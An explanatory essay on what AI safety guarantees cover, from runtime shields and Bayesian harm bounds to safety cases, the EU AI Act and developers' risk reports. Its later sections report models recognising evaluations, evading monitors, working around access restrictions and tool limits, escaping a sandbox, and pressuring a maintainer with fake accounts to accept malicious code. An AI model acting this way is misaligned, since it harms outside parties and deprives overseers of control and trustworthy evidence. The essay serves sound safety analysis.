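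A simpler approach limits the risk of each action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that allows an action only if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most λ, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that action. Over n steps, the total risk is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With a limit of 1% per action, this bound reaches 63% after 100 steps. Keeping it to 1% over those 100 steps would require a λ of about 0.01%. The bound assumes that the agent never reaches a state where the shield blocks every action. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and hand over to a pilot if that happens, but other systems may not have that option.

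### A harm bound for an unknown environment

Shields require a model of the environment. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues examine what a runtime check can guarantee when the correct model is unknown. They start with a possibly infinite list of *theories*, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to the harm an action would cause. Each theory has a *prior* probability before any data arrives. Observations update this to a *posterior* probability, which rises for theories that predicted the observations well.

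The check blocks a proposed action if its probability of harm exceeds the acceptable limit under any theory in the *credible set*. To form this set, the check ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | In the credible set if α is at most |
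|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 0.5% | 0.33 |
| C | 8% | 20% | 0.08 |
| D | 2% | 90% | 0.02 |

Averaging over the four theories gives a 3.6% chance of harm. With α = 0.1, the check uses theory B's estimate of 0.5%, which is lower than the average, and with α = 0.01, it uses theory D's estimate of 90%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate in the credible set is never below the true probability of harm. This holds for all times and all proposed actions at once. The observations don't have to be independent, so the agent's own choices can influence them.

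### Why the bound holds at all times

The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory, so W rises when the data makes the true theory look less likely. Suppose the truth is a fair coin, the only other theory is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and each theory has a prior of one half. W then starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the posterior of the truth falls to 0.36 and W rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the posterior rises to 0.83 and W falls to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, both outcomes are equally likely, and the expected value of W after the flip is still 2.

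Each observation multiplies W by a ratio: the observation's probability under the weighted mixture of all the theories, divided by its probability under the true theory. When this ratio is averaged over what the true theory would produce, the true theory's probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of the mixture's probabilities, which is at most 1. W therefore never increases on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

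Because W never increases on average, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If W were a share price with a higher chance of reaching that level, a trader could profit on average by buying at the start and selling if it got there, which is impossible when the price never increases on average. So the posterior of the true theory has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 5% of its prior, however long the process runs.

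Otherwise, the true theory's posterior always stays above α, so the theory remains in the credible set. The highest estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true theory's. The operator can apply this bound after every observation without dividing the allowed error among the checks, as a developer who repeats a test must.

### The truth needs a prior

The right α depends on the prior of the true theory, which the operator doesn't know. With a fixed α, the guarantee covers every theory with a prior above α/δ. Since the priors add up to 1, there are fewer than δ/α of these. If δ = 5% and α = 0.00005, for example, the guarantee covers every theory with a prior above 1 in 1,000, and there are fewer than 1,000 such theories. A smaller α covers more theories, but no single α covers an infinite list. The guarantee is therefore uniform over a finite part of the list and nonuniform over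 the whole list, like the weighted guarantee in structural risk minimisation.

Bengio and colleagues also give a version for independent observations, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm (D in the table). This version works after a finite number of observations that the theorem leaves unspecified, so the operator can't tell when the protection begins.

If the true theory isn't on the list, its prior is zero and the harm bound gives no guarantee. The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that this makes the guarantee circular, because checking that the list contains an adequate theory of the world is the original safety problem in another form. The objection is strong for systems in open-ended settings, but engineers may be able to justify the list independently in a narrow setting, such as a machine with a few known failure modes.

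The post goes too far in claiming there is no fallback. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the posterior can still converge to the theories on the list that are closest to the truth. But this offers little assurance of safety, because the theory that best predicts ordinary observations may be wrong about a rare harm.

Data may also fail to distinguish a theory about whether harm occurs from a theory about whether a sensor records it. The two make the same predictions while the sensor works, so no amount of data from that period favours either. With a small enough α, the credible set is likely to contain both. If tampering with the sensor counts as harmful under the theory about actual harm, the check can block the first attempt to tamper.

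### How caution blocks useful actions

The bound guarantees that the check won't underestimate harm but doesn't limit how much the check overestimates it. One credible theory that predicts disaster is enough to block an action, however safe the action really is.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, aiming for a high reward, but a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The rewards depended on one of 1,024 hidden settings, all equally likely at the start. A guarantee with 95% confidence would need an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

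When α was close to 0, the check blocked almost every action, which kept both explosions and reward low. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a check that averaged over all the settings, which lacks the theorem's guarantee. The check was therefore useful in this game only at values of α too large for that guarantee to be strong.

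In the experiments, larger values of α gave estimates that were at least as high as the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

A practical version would also have to approximate the posterior probabilities and search for the credible theory that predicts the most danger, probably with neural networks. Bengio and colleagues list these networks' errors as an open problem, because an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the networks underestimate.

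### The gap between the model and the world

Even a perfect proof about a system holds only relative to a model of the world. In the framework of *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), an AI agent must supply a proof before each tool call that the call respects an agreed contract, and a trusted program checks the proof before allowing the call. The contract's constraints hold even if the agent is malicious, but only in the cases that the tools' descriptions allow. Suppose a family sets a travel budget of 2,000 euros and, according to the booking tool's description, the quoted price includes all fees. If the bank then adds a currency charge, the agent can exceed the budget even though every proof was correct.

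The robot's shield has the same weakness. If the model gives each ramp a 10% chance of a fall and the true figure is 30%, the saturated shield allows falls 15% of the time instead of 5%. Designing the shield for the worst figure in a range gives a uniform guarantee over all the models in that range. But the evidence that the true figure lies in the range has to come from tests, so the guarantee is no more certain than those tests. Learned world models, whose errors can reverse the ranking of two policies, need the same kind of evidence.

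Even with a correct model, a system can still be unsafe if it misjudges which state it is in. Scarbro and colleagues study an aircraft that uses a camera to estimate its position on a taxiway. They use conformal prediction to turn each image into a set of possible positions, and their shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every position in the set. This reduced the risk of reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield that assumed perfect perception.

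However, the guarantee that Scarbro and colleagues aim for would ensure only that after each action there is very likely still a safe way to continue, provided that the aircraft perceives its position perfectly from then on. It also requires calibration images from the same distribution as those the aircraft encounters while the shield is operating. This is hard to arrange in advance because the shield affects where the aircraft goes, and so which images it encounters.

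## What each guarantee permits in practice

Every guarantee described so far, whether it comes from a proof or a sample, holds only under certain conditions. Anyone deciding whether to release a model to the public, or whether a hospital may use it, needs to know those conditions as well as the bound. The table gives the broadest decision each kind of guarantee can support.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Decision it permits | What voids it |
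|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every deployment in the family is acceptably safe | A proof, or tests whose confidence covers all members at once | Customers' deployments belong to the family | General release to the whole family | A deployment outside the family, or a new policy |
| Average: at most a stated share fails | A random sample, as in the margin certificate | Real use resembles the sample, and the system treats tests like real use | Release within stated limits, with separate tests for intolerable failures | A change in the mix of uses, or different behaviour in tests |
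| Task-specific: one deployment is acceptably safe | Tests or a proof for that deployment | The deployment stays as it was | Approval of that use | New tools, users, instructions or fine-tuning |
| Nonuniform: the method succeeds with enough data, but the amount depends on the deployment | A theorem about the method, and results so far | People can detect and reverse mistakes | Supervised use with continued monitoring | An irreversible mistake, or a monitor that misses mistakes |

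Uniform guarantees are rare for a language model's behaviour but easier to get for external restrictions on it. A payment system that rejects every transfer above 100 euros does so whatever the model proposes, just as a shield works for every policy.

Whether an average guarantee is good enough depends on how failures affect the people who experience them. Suppose a system fails for ten of a company's 1,000 customers. If it sorts email, those ten can notice and cancel, but if it sets insulin doses, the first sign of failure may be an injury.

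### Operating domains

Makers of automated vehicles define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work, such as mapped city streets without snow at speeds below 70 km/h. They rarely promise safe driving everywhere. A uniform guarantee is more realistic when it only has to cover this smaller family of deployments.

The vehicle also has to recognise when it is about to leave the domain, and stop safely. Suppose snow falls on 10,000 planned trips a year and the detector misses the snow on 2% of them. The vehicle makes those 200 trips without any guarantee, however good the evidence about dry roads is.

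Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply the idea to agents that use language models. Their domain covers physical conditions and sensors, but also access rights, privacy and the time of day. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms. The robot's plan goes through three checks:

1. Before the robot looks at its surroundings, a check compares the plan with the caregiver's request and the applicable rules. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours, for instance.
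2. Using sensor data, another check decides whether the robot may act in the current conditions. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows a dim corridor only at reduced speed.
3. A final check monitors the robot's movements as it carries out the plan.

If each of the three checks' guarantees holds with probability 99%, all three hold together with probability at least 97%, by the union bound. But the middle check, like the aircraft's shield, can let an unsafe action through if its estimate of the surroundings is wrong. Bensalem and colleagues list changes in the deployment over time as an open problem.

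They also argue that no single layer of checks can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different stages. This rules out less than it seems to, since they count a single component that checks at all three stages as an implicit version of the same three-layer design.

### Starting conditions and safety cases

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers on *cyber-physical systems*, such as cars and drones, in which software controls a physical process. They found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions that must hold for the guarantees to apply to a real system. That is about four assumptions per paper. Even if each one is 95% likely to hold in some deployment, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%.

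Safety was the most common kind of guarantee in the survey, but it often depended on the system's starting conditions. A proof for a drone might cover only flights that begin at least five metres from any wall. The guarantee can be uniform over all those starting points, but it doesn't apply if a pilot hands over control two metres from a wall. Similarly, a language model agent's starting state includes its conversation so far and any saved notes, so tests that always begin with an empty conversation are weak evidence about an agent that resumes a week-old task.

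The papers were often vague about their assumptions on sensors and perception, and they rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state any dependence on starting conditions and test their assumptions about sensing. The survey covers what researchers write down, so it doesn't show how often the assumptions fail in use.

Engineers can record such conditions in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. The main claim might be that a warehouse robot will hit someone on fewer than one trip in a million. It could depend on three other claims: the robot detects people ten metres away in normal light, it can stop within two metres, and the warehouse lights stay on. Tests support the detection and stopping claims, while the warehouse owner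 takes responsibility for the lights. If the lights fail, everyone can see which claim no longer holds. A safety case can still omit a hazard nobody thought of.

### Is safety a property of a model?

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will attach a genuine invoice or malicious software. Because the text is the same in both cases, a model that refuses to write it for a criminal also refuses to write it for an honest company. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in email filters.

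Loss depends on both the policy π and the deployment e, so "this model is safe" is incomplete unless we specify which deployments it covers. This favours approving one use at a time. But once we specify a family of deployments, "safe in every deployment in this family" is a meaningful claim about a model. The claim is false for some families, as the email and two-switch examples show.

Defenders of duties on model developers reply that developers release a general model for uses nobody has listed, so if the only evidence concerns listed uses, there is none for the others. They add that the developer is often the only party that can examine or change the model's training, and that if developers did not test the model, a thousand customers would have to repeat many of the same tests.

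Each argument is right about a different kind of harm. Whether an email is fraudulent depends on facts that the model doesn't have. Detailed help with a biological weapon is dangerous to give to almost anyone, so a developer can reasonably test for that ability before any customer decides how to use the model.

However, safeguards inside or around a model do not make it uniformly safe. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that testers found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a general method rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. This makes misuse harder but may not stop a determined attacker.

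### Both approaches in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates both uses and models. Many of its strictest rules depend on a system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider specifies. A system for screening job applicants is generally high-risk, whatever model it contains. The provider must manage the risks of that purpose and of foreseeable misuse, and tell users what accuracy to expect. The Act therefore requires something close to a task-specific guarantee, which a substantial modification voids until the system is assessed again.

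Other rules apply to general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require the developer to prove that the model is safe in every deployment, which no developer could do.

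The two sets of rules overlap when a customer changes a system's purpose. A company that uses a general chatbot to screen job applicants can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Most of the high-risk rules were also due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A buyer in December 2026 should therefore check which dates apply.

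### Reading a developer's risk report

Anthropic combines these approaches in its latest models. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards in these areas, and organisations must apply for access. In the table's terms, Fable is a general release and Mythos is a release within stated limits.

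Anthropic makes the main safety argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) and updates that argument in each new model's *system card*, a document describing the model's tests. The report resembles a safety case, with numbered claims and a list of limitations. The table below classifies the report's main claims about *misalignment*, which here means a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the previous version.

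| Anthropic's claim | Kind of claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities | Uniform, if true of every deployment | New tools or prompts may reveal more |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Average | Harm concentrated in one deployment |
| Unknown severe misalignment that is *pervasive* is very unlikely | A judgment about one pattern of failure | Misalignment that appears only in some contexts |
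| Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Average | The contexts nobody tested |
| Safeguards will probably prevent catastrophe through specified pathways | Task-specific, with one argument per pathway | Pathways not on the list |
| The analysis of threats is sufficient | Uniform, since it covers every serious threat | Threats nobody thought of |
| Monitors found certain kinds of misbehaviour in under 0.01% of completions | Average | Cases the monitors missed |

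A model could have no pervasive misalignment, meaning misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere, and still be dangerous in one deployment in 1,000. Anthropic therefore needs the separate claim about particular contexts, but that claim concerns expected harm, so it doesn't guarantee that each context is safe.

Four arguments support the pervasive claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic words each argument more cautiously than the overall claim. Combining them makes sense if they fail for different reasons. If each had a 20% chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong only 0.16% of the time if their errors were independent, but up to 20% of the time if one flaw could undermine them all. One possible shared flaw, at least for the arguments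 based on behaviour, is that models may recognise tests, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

The 0.01% in the last row covers cases such as Mythos 5.1 working around a safety filter or a broken permission check. If the monitors caught only half of them, the true rate could be up to 0.02%. Anthropic states that in these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The same card reports that safety instructions on Anthropic's chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so here too the results depend on the deployment's instructions.

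A low rate of misbehavior also doesn't guarantee low harm. *Alignment Assessment (Part 1)*, a summary of the system card for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic considered the model both its best-aligned and probably its riskiest in terms of alignment. A more capable model may misbehave half as often but do ten times as much damage each time, making the expected harm five times as high.

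### Thresholds, dates and outside checks

To test a claim that a model is below a danger threshold, people need to know where the threshold is. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns help with developing new weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that it is unclear what score would have changed it. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce one set of results without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. The increase is evidence of growing capability, but without a stated limit it can't show how close the model is to the threshold. The August report also changed Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing its conclusions with earlier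 ones.

The evidence also has a date. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report's coverage date was July 15. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these were METR's observations on September 23, based on access through Anthropic's programming interface and some information from the company. It refers readers to a later assessment for which METR had much more internal information.

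Outside review helps, but its value depends on access. A review based only on a company's report can find gaps in the argument, but it can't establish that the underlying evidence is complete. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of their review. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

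New evidence can also weaken a claim. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk remains low for Mythos 5.2. A buyer who had approved a use because the risk was "very low" would need to reconsider, even if their own deployment had not changed.

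### What test awareness does to the evidence

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests without a failure. Taken at face value, this gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't. Those 40 give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7%, and only if they are otherwise typical of real use.

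This calculation may be too strict, because it discards every test in which the model suspected it was being tested. A model can suspect this and still behave as it otherwise would. If it has the same suspicion just as often in real use, its behaviour in tests may still be a good guide. That depends on how much its behaviour changes when it believes the situation is real.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a narrower measure from Anthropic. An investigator used tools for interpreting the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript of an automated audit. The scores indicated that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for providing little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better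 or worse, or by how much.

Without an estimate of how test awareness affects behaviour, an audit can leave a wide range of possible misbehaviour rates in real use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain serious misbehaviour and test awareness affected 430. If awareness hid misbehaviour, all 430 could have gone badly in real use, for a total of up to 440. If awareness caused the misbehaviour, because the model thought its actions had no consequences, the true number could be zero. The observed rate of 1% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% to 44%. These are extreme cases, but only evidence about the effect of awareness can narrow the range.

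XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI have different explanations for why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in one set of tests. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models recognised the test.

Test recognition by a model most directly weakens claims about averages, because those claims require the tests to resemble real use. Testing one deployment at a time doesn't solve the problem if the model recognises those tests too. Claims that a model lacks some capability also become weaker, since the model might perform below its ability on a test it recognises. A limit outside the model, such as the 100-euro cap on payments, applies whether or not the model recognises a test.

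Monitoring real use avoids artificial tests, but monitors can miss misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Approval that depends on continued monitoring should therefore require regular tests of whether the monitors still work.

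### When a deployment leaves its limits

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that year in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Any argument that the tests were harmless because the models were isolated therefore had a false premise.

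A voiding event can protect people only if someone notices it, and finding these incidents took a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, about seven months later. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no others as severe.

AISI intentionally allowed internet access in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, it took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer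 into accepting it. This rate is over 2,000 times the 0.01% that Anthropic later reported for Mythos 5.1's internal use. The two figures measure different behaviour in different models, so they don't contradict each other, but an average over ordinary work can't replace a test of an unusual deployment.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less serious cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Each of its four categories involves a limit that a developer might have taken for granted:

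| What Claude did | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|
| Used a software flaw to run commands on a server | The agent only uses a site's normal functions |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real site | The agent doesn't submit anything it shouldn't |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee | The agent stops when it lacks access |
| Used link shorteners to get around limits in its web tool | The tool determines which pages the agent can reach |

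Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact. It still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, withdrawing permission for a whole type of deployment until it had better evidence.

The last row shows how agents differ from cars. A car can drive out of its operating domain but can't change the weather or the speed limit, whereas an agent can sometimes remove the limits on its own operation. If a safety claim assumes that an agent stays within its permissions, and only instructions keep it there, that assumption is itself a claim about the agent's behaviour and needs its own evidence.

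After its incident, UK AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). It paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during the tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October 1 it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

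A barrier outside the model also needs testing. When an external partner tested Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its *sandbox* (the closed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.
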